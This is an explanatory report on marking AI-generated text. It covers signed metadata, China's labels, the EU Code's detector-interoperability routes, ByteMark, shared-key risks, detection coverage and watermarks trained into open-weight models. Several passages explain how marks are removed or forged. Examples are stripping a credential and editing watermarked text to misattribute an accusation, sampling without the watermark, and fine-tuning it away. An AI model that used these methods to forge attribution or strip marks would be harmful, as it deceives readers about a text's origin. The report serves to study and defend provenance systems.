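The Chinese label is simpler than a Content Credential and easier to fake. The Chinese standard lets a provider add its own security data, but it does not require a signature that outsiders can verify against a shared trust list, so anyone who can edit a file's metadata can insert a label that names the wrong provider. However, Chinese law requires platforms to act on the label, while C2PA only defines how to write and verify a credential.

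Neither system can read the other's labels automatically. A C2PA validator requires a signed manifest and does not accept an "AIGC" entry as one, while a platform that searches only for the "AIGC" entry will not find it in a C2PA manifest. Software can support both, but developers have to add support for each separately. A Chinese label converted to C2PA would still lack the original provider's signature.

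One file can carry both labels, although the order may matter. Adding the Chinese label to a PDF after signing it changes the file's bytes and may break the C2PA hash. A company can avoid this by adding the label before signing. C2PA also lets the signer exclude some metadata from the hash, but the credential then doesn't protect that metadata against changes.

China's visible label has the advantage of staying with text that is copied in full. When providers let users download, copy or export AI-generated content, they must ensure that the resulting file includes the label. If someone then pastes the complete text into an email, a notice at its beginning or end goes with it, and the recipient needs no software to read it. Anyone can delete the notice, although the Measures prohibit doing so maliciously. Providers may also supply unlabelled content to users who ask for it and accept responsibility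 for labelling it, as long as the providers keep records for at least six months.

### Do metadata and watermarks cover each other's weaknesses?

The case for using both marks is that signed metadata resists forgery and a watermark stays with copied text. The EU Code builds on this idea by applying its requirements to a provider's marks together, so neither mark has to meet every requirement on its own.

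Combining C2PA credentials with watermarks helps in ordinary use. A short statement in a PDF may contain too few words for a watermark, but its credential works at any length. A long report pasted into an email loses its credential but keeps its watermark. Many people have no access to a text detector, though, so they would benefit only from the credential. A 100-word statement copied out of its PDF may have neither.

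Puccetti gives a counterexample for deliberate abuse, in which a forger removes the credential and then edits the text. Suppose ChatGPT writes a 400-token report stating that auditors found "no evidence of fraud". The forger copies the text into a new file, which leaves the credential behind, and changes "no" to "clear". In the earlier green-list example, this edit lowers the expected z-score only from 6.0 to about 5.9, so the provider's detector would still flag the report, and readers might believe that ChatGPT had made the accusation.

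The original credential would have exposed the change, but nobody reading the new file can tell that the credential ever existed. A missing credential is not suspicious either, because honest people also lose them whenever they copy text.

Combining the two results differently does not solve this. If a newspaper attributes a text to OpenAI when it finds either the watermark or the metadata, the forged report passes because it carries the watermark. If the newspaper requires both, the forgery fails, but so does every genuine passage that someone has copied out of its file, because copying leaves the metadata behind.

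It is better to draw a different conclusion from each mark. A valid credential from OpenAI supports the claim that this is the file OpenAI signed. A watermark alone supports only the weaker claim that an OpenAI model probably produced much of the wording, and nobody should use it to attribute a particular sentence. Providers could explain this difference alongside each detection result.

C2PA also offers a possible technical remedy when a file loses its manifest. Software can use a watermark or a fingerprint of the content to find a copy of the manifest in an online repository. The text watermarks that Anthropic and OpenAI now use cannot do this, because they show only that a mark is present and do not identify a particular document. Some watermarks can encode a longer message, as Puccetti notes, and a fingerprint could find nearly identical texts.

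But recovering the PDF's manifest would not be enough to expose the forged report. The manifest's hash covers the PDF's bytes, not just its words, so even an honest copy in an email would fail to match. To show that "clear" used to be "no", the provider would also have to store the report's original wording. The Code lets providers log their output but doesn't require it, and providers that do must give users control over what is stored. A forger who generates the original text himself could turn the logging off.

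## Ways to join separate detectors

Any C2PA-aware tool can read a Content Credential, whichever company signed it, but each text watermark has its own detector. The EU's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* requires signatories to make those detectors work together by February 2, 2027. CEPIC, an association of picture agencies, points out that for now anyone checking for watermarks has to try each system in turn.

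Measure 3.4 of the Code offers four routes, and each signatory must take at least one:

- a standard query interface, through which any compatible tool can send a text to the providers' detectors and interpret the answers
- a signpost, meaning a publicly readable mark in the text that tells people which detector to use
- a detector that several signatories run together and that any other signatory can join
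- another solution that connects the signatories' detectors about as well

Whichever route they take, it must not make existing watermarks less robust, and it must include safeguards against misuse.

Letting providers choose among routes could keep their detectors separate. If Anthropic built a query interface and OpenAI used a signpost, each could argue that it had met the deadline, yet a tool designed for one would not work with the other. The Code partly addresses this by requiring shared detectors to work with other detection solutions and query interfaces to accommodate tools that read signposts, but somebody would still have to build the connections.

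### Routing a text to every detector

A query interface changes the least, because providers keep their own watermarks, keys and detectors. If the newspaper editor had a tool that used one, she would check her memo like this:

1. She submits the memo once.
2. The tool looks for a signpost or metadata that identifies the provider. If it finds one, it contacts only that provider. The Code asks signatories to avoid needless traffic in this way.
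3. If it finds nothing, it sends the memo to every participating provider in the same format.
4. Each provider runs its own detector and returns the result in a shared format, and the tool combines the results.

The tool spares her nine submissions. It can correct for multiple testing if the providers return p-values, but not if they return fixed yes-or-no answers. Passing the p-values on to users would help attackers.

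The tool could run on a trusted server that receives the p-values, makes the correction and shows the user only a combined yes or no. Alternatively, the request could state how many detectors the tool is using, so that each provider can apply a suitable threshold from a short fixed list.

One inaccurate detector can also make a joint check unreliable. Suppose nine detectors have a false positive rate of 0.1% and a tenth has a rate of 5%. The chance that at least one flags a human-written text is then about 5.9%, mostly because of the tenth detector. The tool's operator would need to test each detector on human writing before including it. They should also test it on text from rival models, since the Code mentions this only as an option for providers' own accuracy tests.

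If one of ten providers' detection services is down, a combined result of "no watermark found" would be misleading. The tool should report that nine detectors found nothing and the tenth did not respond.

Routing is hardest on small providers. Suppose people check 100,000 texts a day through the interface and none of the texts has a signpost. A provider whose model wrote 1% of them has to test all 100,000, as the largest provider does. The fees that the Code lets small providers charge would recover little of this cost, because the most likely users of such a tool are newsrooms, schools and other groups exempt from the fees.

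### A signpost in the text

With a signpost, the editor's software reads a public mark indicating that the memo probably came from, say, OpenAI, and sends the memo only to OpenAI's detector. One company sees the memo instead of ten, and false positives don't add up because only one test is run. The signpost doesn't have to be proof, because the provider's own detector confirms or rejects the attribution.

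In a PDF or Word document, signed metadata can already identify the provider. This is harder in free-form text, because anyone can delete a visible line naming the provider, and invisible characters often disappear when people copy the text. The remaining option is a second statistical watermark with a public key.

A signpost only has to identify the provider, and eight bits would be enough to distinguish 256 providers. *Watermarking Large Language Models in Europe* (2025) mentions a taxonomy that separates watermarks that only show their presence from multi-bit ones, which can also carry information such as the provider's name. The signpost and the private watermark both use the same word choices, so strengthening the signpost weakens the private watermark.

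The green-list example shows how high the price can be. A 400-token text has an expected z of 6.0 when its private watermark uses every token. Suppose ten providers each have a public signpost key, and the software picks the provider whose key gives the highest score:

| Share of tokens used for the signpost | Signpost identifies the right provider | Expected z of the private watermark | Private watermark found at a 1% false positive rate |
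|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 6.0 | over 99% |
| A quarter | 51% | 4.5 | 98% |
| Half | 90% | 3.0 | 75% |

With half the tokens, the two steps together would find only about two-thirds of marked texts. Sending the same text without a signpost to all ten detectors, each with a 0.1% false positive rate, would find more than 99%. The provider could recover some of the loss by also counting the signpost as evidence, but anyone can forge the public part. A statistical signpost therefore works better for long texts than for short ones such as memos, and it might conflict with the Code's rule against weakening other watermarks.

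A forged signpost can also send a detection tool to the wrong provider. If someone adds Anthropic's signpost to a ChatGPT text, a tool that relies only on the signpost will query only Anthropic, get a negative result and never test for OpenAI's watermark. It is safer to use the signpost to decide which provider to query first, and to try the others if the first result is negative. Human-written texts normally have no signpost, so the tool would have to query every provider or stop without a watermark test.

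### One detector for several providers

In the Code's third route, a consortium runs a single detection service. The editor submits her memo to the consortium, whose software tests it for every member's watermark and returns one answer. If the consortium holds the members' keys, the memo doesn't have to go to the individual companies.

Because the operator sees every score, it can correct for multiple testing without revealing the scores. Wang and Li describe two ways to do this: dividing the false positive rate among the tests, or comparing the highest score from all the tests with the highest scores that human-written texts receive. The second method has almost no advantage if the detectors' errors are independent, but if the same repetitive texts tend to raise several scores at once, it allows a lower threshold and so misses fewer marked texts.

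One break-in, however, could expose every member's key. Rivals would also have to agree on who runs the service, who pays for it, and who is liable for false accusations. The Code requires the consortium to admit any signatory, including small companies, subject to safeguards for confidential technical information. Small providers could benefit most, since they would share the running costs instead of operating a public service alone. But their share could still be substantial if larger members designed an expensive system.

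### Centralised and decentralised verifiers

The Code doesn't settle who should run a service that routes texts. In his study for the European Commission, Puccetti proposes two arrangements.

A trusted public authority backs his centralised verifier, and providers join voluntarily. The verifier first checks for signed metadata. If the metadata is authentic, it gives the user an answer without sending the text to any provider. If the metadata is missing or fails authentication, it sends the text to every participating provider. The providers run the tests themselves, so their keys stay private, but they must agree on one standard for connecting to the verifier and on requirements for issuing signed credentials.

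The verifier would see every submitted text and could log who sent it. It could hide the user's identity from the providers, which would help an editor checking a memo about one of them, though the memo's wording might still reveal its origin. But if the verifier were part of a government, a newspaper with a leaked government document might prefer to contact the providers directly. The verifier could also refuse a user or drop a provider, and a provider could reject or delay the verifier's requests.

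Participants in a workshop for the study thought that a single standard might be too demanding for providers. Puccetti therefore also suggests a decentralised version, in which several third parties run their own verifiers and a central authority only decides which of them to trust. The editor could then pick an operator she trusts and switch to another if it blocked her.

Each third-party verifier might cover only some providers. Someone who used two verifiers that both contact Anthropic would have to count Anthropic's two answers as one. Puccetti expects third-party verifiers to reduce the standardisation burden, because each could set its own standards. That is true for a provider that joins one verifier, but a small provider that wanted every verifier to recognise its text might have to support several interfaces.

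Both versions depend on cooperation. Puccetti concludes that no marking method can meet the interoperability requirement unless providers agree with one another and with regulators. He also argues that providers, not the people checking a text, should pay for marking and detection.

### A common watermark: ByteMark

Even if all providers used the same watermark with the same key, today's methods would not let one test replace many. SynthID-Text and the green list compute their scores from token numbers, and every tokenizer numbers its vocabulary differently. The word "model" is a single token in all six tokenizers that Wang and Li compared, but it is number 1566 in Pythia, 1614 in Qwen2.5 and 2042 in OpenLLaMA. The hash function therefore produces unrelated results for the same word, even with the same key. Tokenizers also split longer words differently, as the example of "watermark" showed.

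In Wang and Li's tests, using the wrong tokenizer cut green-list detection from 99.6% to less than 2%, much as it did for SynthID-Text. Some watermarks instead choose among whole sentences by meaning, and they depend in the same way on the software that represents meaning as numbers. When the researchers replaced that software, average detection rates fell from over 90% to between 4% and 9%.

Their alternative, ByteMark, ignores tokens and uses the bytes in which computers store text. In UTF-8, the usual encoding, an English letter takes one byte and many other characters take two to four. The bytes are the same whichever model wrote the text. To choose the next token, a participating model's software takes these steps:

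1. It goes through each candidate token byte by byte. From the secret key, the eight preceding bytes and the byte itself, it computes a number u between 0 and 1.
2. It averages the u's of all the bytes in the token.
3. It gives a bonus to the quarter of the vocabulary with the highest averages. The bonus multiplies those tokens' odds against the others by about 7.4.
4. It draws a token at random from the adjusted probabilities.

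Wang and Li illustrate the idea with a simpler version that uses letters and green lists. If the candidate token is "tea", and "t" and "a" are green in their positions but "e" is not, it scores two-thirds. Each model applies the rule to its own vocabulary, but the detector needs only the letters.

ByteMark's detector recomputes u for every byte in the text and counts each combination of a byte and its preceding bytes only once. If m combinations remain and their mean is ū, the test statistic is

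z = √(12m) × (ū − 1/2)

In unmarked text, ū should be close to 0.5. Wang and Li report scores for 50 marked texts, which averaged about 417 distinct combinations each. The median z was 4.81, which corresponds to a ū of about 0.568 for a text of average length. The lowest z among the marked texts was 2.73, and the highest among 50 human texts was 2.38.

In the main experiment, the researchers had three small open models, with 1.4 to about 3 billion parameters, continue web pages and Wikipedia articles and answer questions. At a 1% false positive rate, one detector found between 99.3% and 99.6% of the marked texts without information about which model had written them. After the researchers deleted 15% of the words at random, or inserted random tokens equal to 15% of the length, a marked text still scored higher than a human one more than 99% of the time. Generation ran at 97.4% of its normal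 speed, compared with 0.8% to 28.6% for the sentence-level methods, which are slower because they generate many sentences and discard most of them.

A common watermark has its biggest advantage over separate watermarks when several models write one text. When three models took turns writing a document with ByteMark, the signal stayed level throughout. In the earlier example of a 300-token text by three models, each provider's separate detector had an expected z of only 1.7. With a common watermark of the same strength, the expected z for the whole text would be 5.2.

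The watermark also survives a rewrite if the rewriting model takes part. Wang and Li tested this with the three rewriting models from their SynthID-Text experiment. The table shows how often a rewritten text scored higher than a human-written one, where guessing would give 50%.

| Rewriting model | Takes part and adds ByteMark | Does not take part |
|---|---|---|
| Parrot | 99.9% | 96.9% |
| Mistral-7B | 98.9% | 83.5% |
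| DIPPER | nearly 100% | 75.0% |

A common watermark removes the incentive to pass text from one participating model to another, but it is no more resistant to outside models than current watermarks are.

These results come from much smaller models than Claude or ChatGPT, and more capable models tend to leave less room for a watermark. ByteMark's bonus also shifts the model's probabilities, which SynthID-Text avoids. Wang and Li outline a byte-based version of SynthID-Text's method but have not tested it. Any provider that adopted ByteMark would have to keep its old detector for text it had already marked.

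Detecting the common mark shows only that some participating model processed the text. That may be enough for a school, but a journalist investigating an influence campaign might need to know which provider's model the campaign used. A provider also couldn't use the mark to show that a text didn't come from its own model.

### If the shared key leaks or a member misuses it

Every provider using ByteMark needs the shared key for each token its models write, so the key cannot be kept only in a single detection centre. Wang and Li warn that wider use means more parties hold the key, and that a leak would expose every participant. If each of ten companies had an independent 1% chance of leaking the key in a given year, the chance of at least one leak that year would be about 9.6%. If each provider had its own key, a leak would compromise only that provider's watermark.

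If the shared key leaked, the providers would have to switch to a new one together. A detector could keep testing for the old key to identify older texts, but pasted text has no reliable date, so a positive result might come from text a provider's model generated or from a forgery made after the leak.

A dishonest member already has the key, so it could watermark a fabricated statement. The detector would report only that a participating model had processed the statement. Because all members use the same key, the watermark could not show which one was responsible. A member could also sell unlimited detection to people who want to remove watermarks. Contracts and audits of members' servers might deter this, but an audit cannot show what someone does with a copy of the key elsewhere. The risk grows with every new member, so it is hard to admit small companies freely while keeping the key safe.

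As a compromise, providers could share ByteMark's public specification but each use their own key. A joint detector could then test any text without knowing the tokenizer and identify the provider, and separate keys would limit the damage from a leak. The detector would need about 47% more text to test ten keys as reliably as one, and texts that combine output from several models would again be hard to detect. This seems the better option for providers that don't fully trust each other.

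### How the routes compare

| Route | False positives | Privacy | Security | Cost to small providers | Agreement needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Query interface | Add up unless the tool corrects for them | Text may reach every provider | Providers keep their keys | High, since they test every routed text | Format of requests and results |
| Signpost | One test if the signpost is right | Usually one provider sees the text | Forgers can misdirect checks | Fewer checks, but changes to how models write | Signpost format |
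| Consortium detector | The operator can correct for them | One operator sees the text | One break-in may expose all keys | Shared, depending on fees | Governance, keys, liability and admission |
| Centralised verifier | It can correct if providers return scores | Verifier and providers see the text | Providers keep their keys | High, as with the query interface | One standard and one authority |
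| Decentralised verifiers | Users may count a detector twice | Users choose a verifier, but providers still see the text | Providers keep their keys | Possibly several interfaces | Several looser standards |
| Common watermark and key | One test | One key holder sees the text | One leak affects every member | Cheap to test, but changes to how models write | Same method, same key and mutual trust |

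### The precedent in images and audio

For images, video and audio, rival companies already share a detector. Google launched its SynthID Detector in 2025. Its first partner was the chip maker Nvidia, which used the SynthID watermark in AI-generated video, according to Google's *SynthID Detector*. InfoQ (2026) reported that OpenAI, the South Korean internet company Kakao and the voice-generation company ElevenLabs had also adopted SynthID by May 2026. The detector now recognises marks from Google, OpenAI, Nvidia and Kakao, and Google DeepMind's *Google SynthID* lists Apple as coming soon.

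Simons (2026), in *Google's cross-model AI detection tool is finally available for all*, notes that the Gemini app still detects only Google's marks, and OpenAI's website detects only OpenAI's. If the fact-checker in Warsaw uploads a photograph to the shared portal, one search covers all four companies, but she needs an account with Google, Apple or OpenAI to log in.

The technology made this much easier for images than it would be for text. *SynthID-Image* (2025) describes a watermark that software adds to a finished picture, so it works with any image generator. The hidden message can vary, so one system can serve different models and users. An image of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels has about three million colour values that software can adjust slightly without visible effect. A 400-token text has only 400 choices, many of them nearly fixed, and software can add a watermark to finished text only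 by rewording it. Text providers therefore have to build the watermark into the way each model writes.

The partners also accepted a watermark and a detector from one supplier. This resembles the Code's shared detector, except that one company controls it. OpenAI uses SynthID for images but developed textGrain for text, although Google had already released SynthID-Text as open source. Rijo quotes OpenAI's explanation that text needed separate treatment because of "how easily it can be rewritten, translated, or edited".

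### Progress towards the deadline

In early December 2026, two months before the deadline, there was no publicly known common query interface or signpost format for text watermarks. There was also no known shared text detector, joint plan by providers, or text watermark standard from a standards body.

The Code encourages signatories to join a task force that would work on common methods and share good practice. In September, the European Commission still said its Signatory Taskforces "will be set up". Membership could be broad. The Commission says about half of the roughly 190 organisations that had signed by the end of July were small and recent companies. Makers of detection tools can also sign the providers' part of the Code.

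Rijo reports that OpenAI plans to release textGrain as open source. Other companies could then adopt the method and outside researchers could examine it, but, as with SynthID-Text, they could not read the provider's own marks.

The query interface is the most realistic choice for February. Anthropic and OpenAI could build one around their existing detectors, whereas a signpost or a common watermark would require changing how their models write and would not help with text already in circulation. The deadline matters because market surveillance authorities will monitor whether signatories carry out the Code's mandatory measures. Companies that haven't signed are not bound by the deadline, but the AI Act still requires their marking to be interoperable as far as technically feasible, and each must show that its own solution is adequate.

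### A joint detector can still be closed

The Code deals with interoperability and access separately. A provider could meet the February deadline with an interface that only approved organisations may use, because the exception for free-form text lasts until more reliable detection methods become the state of the art, with no fixed end date.

Google's portal shows that joining detectors and opening them are different decisions, since only selected testers could use it for more than a year.

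*Despite the EU AI Act’s watermarking rule, AI firms struggle to recognise* (Byrne, 2026) reports that Scott Aaronson was "gratified" to see the law pass but "disappointed" that the public has no effective detection tools. A joint service for experts would still leave the public without them. Under today's admission rules, it could give the fact-checker in Warsaw a result from Anthropic but none from OpenAI, and the accused student could not use it at all. If the members agreed to admit only users whom all of them accept, the fact-checker could not get Anthropic's result through the service either.

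## AI text that no participating detector can read

Even if every signatory linked its detector to the others and opened the combined system to the public, a lot of AI text would still test as unmarked. The fact-checker in Warsaw would see the same "no watermark found" whether a statement came from a person, a chatbot without a watermark, or a model on somebody's laptop. How much she can learn from that result depends on coverage, the share of AI-generated text that carries a mark she can test for.

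AI text can escape the detectors for five reasons:

| Reason | Example | What could change it |
|---|---|---|
| The provider adds no watermark, or none that a participating detector can find | A chatbot from a company that hasn't signed the Code | The provider starts marking and joins the others |
| Somebody else runs an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download, run and alter | A Qwen model on a rented server | The developer builds a mark into the parameters |
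| A participating provider's mark is off or unreliable | ChatGPT text written in London | The provider changes its settings |
| The text is older than the mark | A ChatGPT essay from 2025 | Nothing, short of rewording the text |
| The text had a mark, but it is too short or someone has edited it | A 100-word quotation | A stronger watermark or a longer sample |

Short and edited texts lower the detection rate, because the detector looks for the right pattern but finds too little of it. The other four reasons lower coverage, and a longer sample doesn't help with those.

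### What a negative result is worth

Suppose a checker has 1,000 texts, half of them written by AI. She can test for only one provider, whose models wrote 20% of the AI texts. That provider's detector finds 80% of the texts that carry its mark and wrongly flags 1% of all other texts.

Suppose someone runs one provider's detector on 500 human texts and 500 AI texts, 100 of which came from that provider's models. The detector misses 20 of those 100. It can't distinguish the other 400 AI texts from human writing, so it flags only 1% of each, and 396 of the AI texts pass along with 495 of the human texts. In total, 911 texts pass, and AI wrote 416 of them. A text that passes therefore still has a 46% chance of being AI-written, compared with 50% before the test.

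In general, let p be the share of all texts that AI wrote, c the coverage, d the detection rate for marked text and α the false positive rate. The chance that an AI-written text passes the check is

m = c(1 − d) + (1 − c)(1 − α)

and the chance that a text is AI-written after a negative result is

P(AI | no mark found) = p·m / (p·m + (1 − p)(1 − α))

The table uses an 80% detection rate and a 1% false positive rate throughout. If the checker uses several detectors, the 1% has to be their combined false positive rate.

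| Share of AI text before the test | After a negative result, 20% coverage | 60% coverage | Full coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4.2% | 2.7% | 1.1% |
| 50% | 46% | 34% | 17% |
| 80% | 77% | 68% | 45% |

The figures in the top row are low mostly because AI wrote few of the essays to begin with. If AI wrote only one essay in 20, an essay is probably human even before it passes the test.

When false positives are rare, a negative result multiplies the odds that AI wrote the text by about 1 − c·d, where c is coverage and d is the detection rate. At 60% coverage and 80% detection, the odds fall by roughly half. Because the two rates are multiplied, a better watermark is of little use while few texts carry one. With 20% coverage, even a detector that caught every text carrying its mark would leave a 44% chance of AI authorship in the example, compared with 46% at 80% detection. At full coverage,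 raising the detection rate from 80% to 95% would cut the chance from 17% to about 5%.

Positive results are much more reliable. With 20% coverage, the detector flags 84 AI texts and 5 human ones, so 94% of the flagged texts are AI-written. Four of the 84 come from other companies' models, so the detector correctly identifies them as AI text but attributes them to the wrong provider.

Coverage also depends on which detectors someone can use. If a newsroom has access only to Anthropic's detector, its coverage cannot exceed the share of AI text that comes from Claude. A regulator with access to every signatory's detector would have higher coverage of the same documents.

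### Large providers missing from the Code

The European Commission's public list of the Code's signatories had grown to 266 organisations by November 18, 2026, but only 103 had signed Section 1, which covers marking and detection. The rest signed only Section 2, which covers labelling by organisations that use AI. Fewer still have text watermarks, because Section 1 is also open to makers of detection tools, and its signatories include companies known for images, voices or video, such as Black Forest Labs, Resemble.ai and Synthesia.

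xAI, Amazon, DeepSeek and Alibaba, all large developers of language models, are absent. Article 50 still applies to any generative system they offer in the EU. *How AI Text Watermarks Work and Where Major Providers Stand* (Hamamoto, 2026) puts the maximum fine at €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

A provider outside the Code may also comply by a different method. Hamamoto notes that Recital 133 of the AI Act lists metadata, fingerprints and logging alongside watermarks. Such a provider could argue that logging everything its model writes satisfies the law. Its text would then have no statistical pattern for anyone to detect.

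**xAI.** Hamamoto looked for a page explaining a text watermark in xAI's Grok chatbot, like the one Anthropic publishes for Claude, and had found none by early November. xAI's terms of service, as ConductAtlas recorded them in May 2026, ask users to credit the service when they use its output, but such a credit is not machine-readable, and anyone who wants to hide the source will leave it out. xAI publishes little about its models in general, so the lack of a watermark page is only weak evidence that Grok has no watermark. Stanford CRFM's *xAI Transparency Report*, which covers Grok 3, found no disclosure of the model's size, its architecture, or any other models it was built on.

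Amazon's own text models are called Nova. *Amazon Nova 2 Lite*, a document from Amazon's cloud division, AWS, describes how the service filters a prompt, sometimes adds information, generates a completion, filters that and returns it. The document mentions no watermark and advises customers to consider disclosing their use of machine learning. But it describes the model as of December 2, 2025, eight months before the EU duty began, so Amazon may have added a mark since. AWS is aware of the law, as one of its blog posts cites the December 2026 deadline and shows media companies how to build a watermarking system for AI-generated audio. On Amazon's cloud service, marking may therefore depend on whether a customer chooses Nova or Claude.

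**DeepSeek and Alibaba.** DeepSeek began labelling all AI-generated content on its platform in September 2025 (Gizmochina, 2025), when China's labelling rules took effect. The rules also apply to Alibaba's chatbot services in China. The hidden label they specify is file metadata, which is lost when someone copies a paragraph. Watermarks are optional, so compliance doesn't show whether either company uses one. Both companies also release open-weight models, and labels on their own platforms don't cover text that other people generate with those models.

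A provider that has signed may not have a working watermark. OpenAI had signed by the end of July but did not announce its text watermark until October.

### Unmarked text from providers that mark

OpenAI doesn't watermark ChatGPT text outside the EU, and both OpenAI and Mistral leave the watermark off by default for developers. Google may have a similar gap. According to Search Engine Journal, Google says SynthID marks text from the Gemini app and website, but that description doesn't cover text from other companies' products built on Gemini.

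These gaps make it risky to estimate coverage from a provider's market share. Suppose 40% of the AI text reaching a newspaper comes from one provider, but half of that text comes through channels where the mark is off. Full access to the provider's detector would give the newspaper 20% coverage, not 40%.

Whether older text has a mark depends on when it was written as well as which model wrote it. Anthropic now lists Claude Opus 4.5 among its marked models, but text the model wrote before Anthropic added the mark has none. The rollout also reached some customers later than others. Hamamoto, citing Anthropic's help page, gives November 10 as the planned completion date for Amazon's Bedrock service, so text Claude wrote there in October may lack a mark that the same model was already adding elsewhere.

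ChatGPT had been generating text for almost four years when OpenAI announced its watermark. This hardly affects a teacher checking last week's homework, but an editor investigating a manuscript from 2025 can't learn anything from a negative result on OpenAI's detector. If she doesn't know when the author wrote the manuscript, she can't tell whether the detector could have identified ChatGPT's text in it.

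### Why anyone who runs a model can leave out the mark

All the watermarks providers now use depend on the sampler, which draws each token. When someone uses Claude or ChatGPT, the provider runs both the model and the sampler, so the user cannot switch off the watermark.

Someone who downloads an open-weight model can compute the probabilities with its parameters and then use any sampler. They can leave out a green-list watermark by not adding the bonus to the green tokens, or leave out SynthID-Text by drawing from the original probabilities instead of running the tournament. In Hugging Face's software library, SynthID-Text is an optional setting that the developer has to turn on. InfoQ's *Major Frontier Model Providers Adopt Watermarking Tech to Comply with EU Regulation* (2026) contrasts hosted services, which can enforce a watermark, with local models, whose operators control the whole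 process.

A developer who published a watermarking sampler with the model and asked people to use it would also have to publish the key the sampler needs, and then anyone could forge the mark. If each operator used a private key instead, text from the same model would carry many different watermarks, and someone checking a text would need a detector for every company that hosts the model.

Companies that host other developers' models are the easiest part of the problem to regulate. A company that offers a chatbot in the EU has to mark its output even if it did not develop the underlying model. Regulators have no comparable point of control over a person who runs a model on a private computer to write an essay or a thousand product reviews.

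Companies on the Code's list also release open-weight models. Google publishes Gemma and Meta has published Llama, and anyone can run these models without a watermark. Someone who knows that a text came from a signatory's model therefore still can't tell whether it should have a watermark. In China, DeepSeek and Alibaba are part of a much larger group of developers, which Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* (2025) calls a diverse open-weight ecosystem.

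### How much text comes from open-weight models

OpenRouter is a service that lets developers send requests to many models. In a December 2025 study of about 100 trillion tokens, OpenRouter and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz found that open-weight models accounted for roughly a third of use on the service by late 2025.

That figure is a year old and measures tokens on one service. It leaves out models that people run on their own computers and the ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini apps, where ordinary users write most of their text. It counts prompts as well as answers, and more than half of the open-weight use was roleplay, which teachers and editors rarely see. The figure also doesn't show how much of the text was unmarked, since a hosting company can add its own watermark.

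Download counts, another common measure, don't show how much people use a model, since one copy may serve a million users and another may never run. Visitor and subscriber counts show how many people use a chatbot, but not how much they write with it. A checker needs the share among the kind of texts she receives, and a newspaper's share will differ from a school's.

Still, the figure allows a rough estimate of the limits. If a third of AI text came from unmarked open-weight models and a checker could test for a mark in all the rest, coverage would be 67%. In the example where AI wrote half of all texts, a text that tested negative would still have a 32% chance of being written by AI. Agreements between commercial providers could not reduce that chance much further unless open-weight models also carried marks.

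### Marks trained into the weights

A developer can try to build the mark into the parameters themselves, also called weights, so that the model favours certain words whichever sampler someone uses. This is sometimes called structural marking. A common method, distillation, works as follows:

1. The developer takes an ordinary model, the teacher, and adds a watermark such as a green list to its sampler.
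2. The teacher writes a large collection of marked texts.
3. The developer trains a second model, the student, to imitate them.
4. The developer releases the student. If it has learned the teacher's preference for green tokens, its text carries the mark even with an ordinary sampler.

*Watermarking Large Language Models in Europe* describes several alternatives. In one, the developer trains a model and a detector together and rewards the model for writing good text that the detector recognises. In others, the developer makes small changes to the weights after training, for example by adding random numbers that also serve as the key.

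In *OpenMarkX*, Xue, Zhao and colleagues (2025) point out practical weaknesses in some of these methods. GaussMark, which adds random noise to the weights, needs the user's prompt for detection, which the newspaper editor with an anonymous memo doesn't have. Another method adds the mark to a set of numbers called the output-layer bias. Models such as Llama, Qwen and Mistral normally have no such bias, so anyone who finds one can delete it.

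In distillation, a student model copies its teacher imperfectly. Xue and colleagues trained a Llama model with 8 billion parameters on text from a copy of the same model that had a green-list watermark. The teacher's text scored higher than unmarked text 99% of the time, but the student's did so only 84% of the time. Guessing would give 50%. Doubling the watermark's bonus for green-list words raised the student's figure to 99%, but made its text less fluent by a standard measure.

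A rule that depends on more of the preceding words is harder for an outsider to work out, but also harder for the student to learn. When the green list depended on the two preceding tokens instead of one, the student's score dropped to 54%, close to guessing, even with the stronger bonus. Google's SynthID-Text experiments used four preceding tokens, so developers probably couldn't train that watermark into an open-weight model by simple imitation.

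Xue and colleagues' solution, OpenMark, replaces the fixed green list with one that the student helps to shape. A small neural network uses about ten preceding words to assign every possible next token a positive or negative score. The researchers train this network and the student together, so the pattern shifts towards something the student can learn. Extra training rules stop the network from always favouring the same words or from setting all the scores to zero, which would be the easiest pattern to imitate. To test a text, the detector averages the scores of the tokens in it.

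OpenMark also prepares the model for later changes. The researchers had found that further training on ordinary text erased a mark, while further training on marked text preserved it. They therefore generated text with the pattern reversed, used it to estimate which weight changes would erase the mark most effectively, and trained the student to keep the mark despite such changes.

The method was tested on three open models with 2.7 to 8 billion parameters. The table shows how often the detector found the mark before and after someone altered the released model.

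| Change to the model | OpenMark | Best earlier method | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92% | – | 1% |
| 300 steps of further training | 70% | 48% | 5% |
| 1,500 steps of further training | 37% | 23% | 5% |
| Averaging its weights equally with those of an unmarked model | 57% | 34% | 5% |

The result for the unaltered model is good enough to be useful. The other results are weaker than they look because they allow five times as many false positives. Suppose all 50 AI essays among the school's 1,000 came from a model that someone has trained for another 1,500 steps, and the school tests for that model's mark. The detector would flag about 18 of those 50 and 47 or 48 of the human essays, so almost three-quarters of the flags would be false.

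Further training, or fine-tuning, is also a normal way to use an open-weight model. A company that fine-tunes a model to teach it the vocabulary of insurance claims may weaken the watermark without meaning to. Someone who wants to remove the watermark could keep training the model until the mark is gone.

*Watermarking Large Language Models in Europe* suggests that marks inside a model may survive such changes better than marks in the data or the finished text, and recommends more research on marks inside a model. It also finds that none of the main types of watermark yet meets all four of the AI Act's criteria. OpenMark's results justify more research on marks inside a model, but not a legal requirement that depends on those marks surviving.

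Even a mark that survived every change would leave some gaps. Unmarked models that people have already downloaded will keep working, and their developers cannot recall them. A developer also has to want to add the mark, and may worry that users will prefer a rival's unmarked model. OpenMark's detector is private too, since the developer keeps both the scoring network and the unmarked teacher, so each developer that adopted OpenMark would add another detector for the checker to query.

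### Does marking push users towards unmarked models?

OpenAI had reason to worry about losing use to rivals without watermarks long before the law required one. In August 2024, the Wall Street Journal reported on a survey in which nearly 30% of ChatGPT users said they would use it less if it added a watermark and a rival did not. OpenAI had a working text watermark at the time but had not released it. According to Hamamoto, the company gave different reasons in public, saying that users could defeat the watermark by translating the text or having another model rewrite it, and that it might stigmatise people who use AI because English is not their first language.

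The survey measured what people expected to do, which is often a poor guide to what they do. Its question also assumed that the rival had no watermark. That assumption is less true now, and Anthropic told its users in August that other major developers had signed the same Code. Someone who leaves Claude to avoid its watermark may find another in Gemini, though not normally in ChatGPT outside the EU. An open-weight model avoids watermarking, but it may write less well, and running a large one takes expensive hardware or a hosting service.

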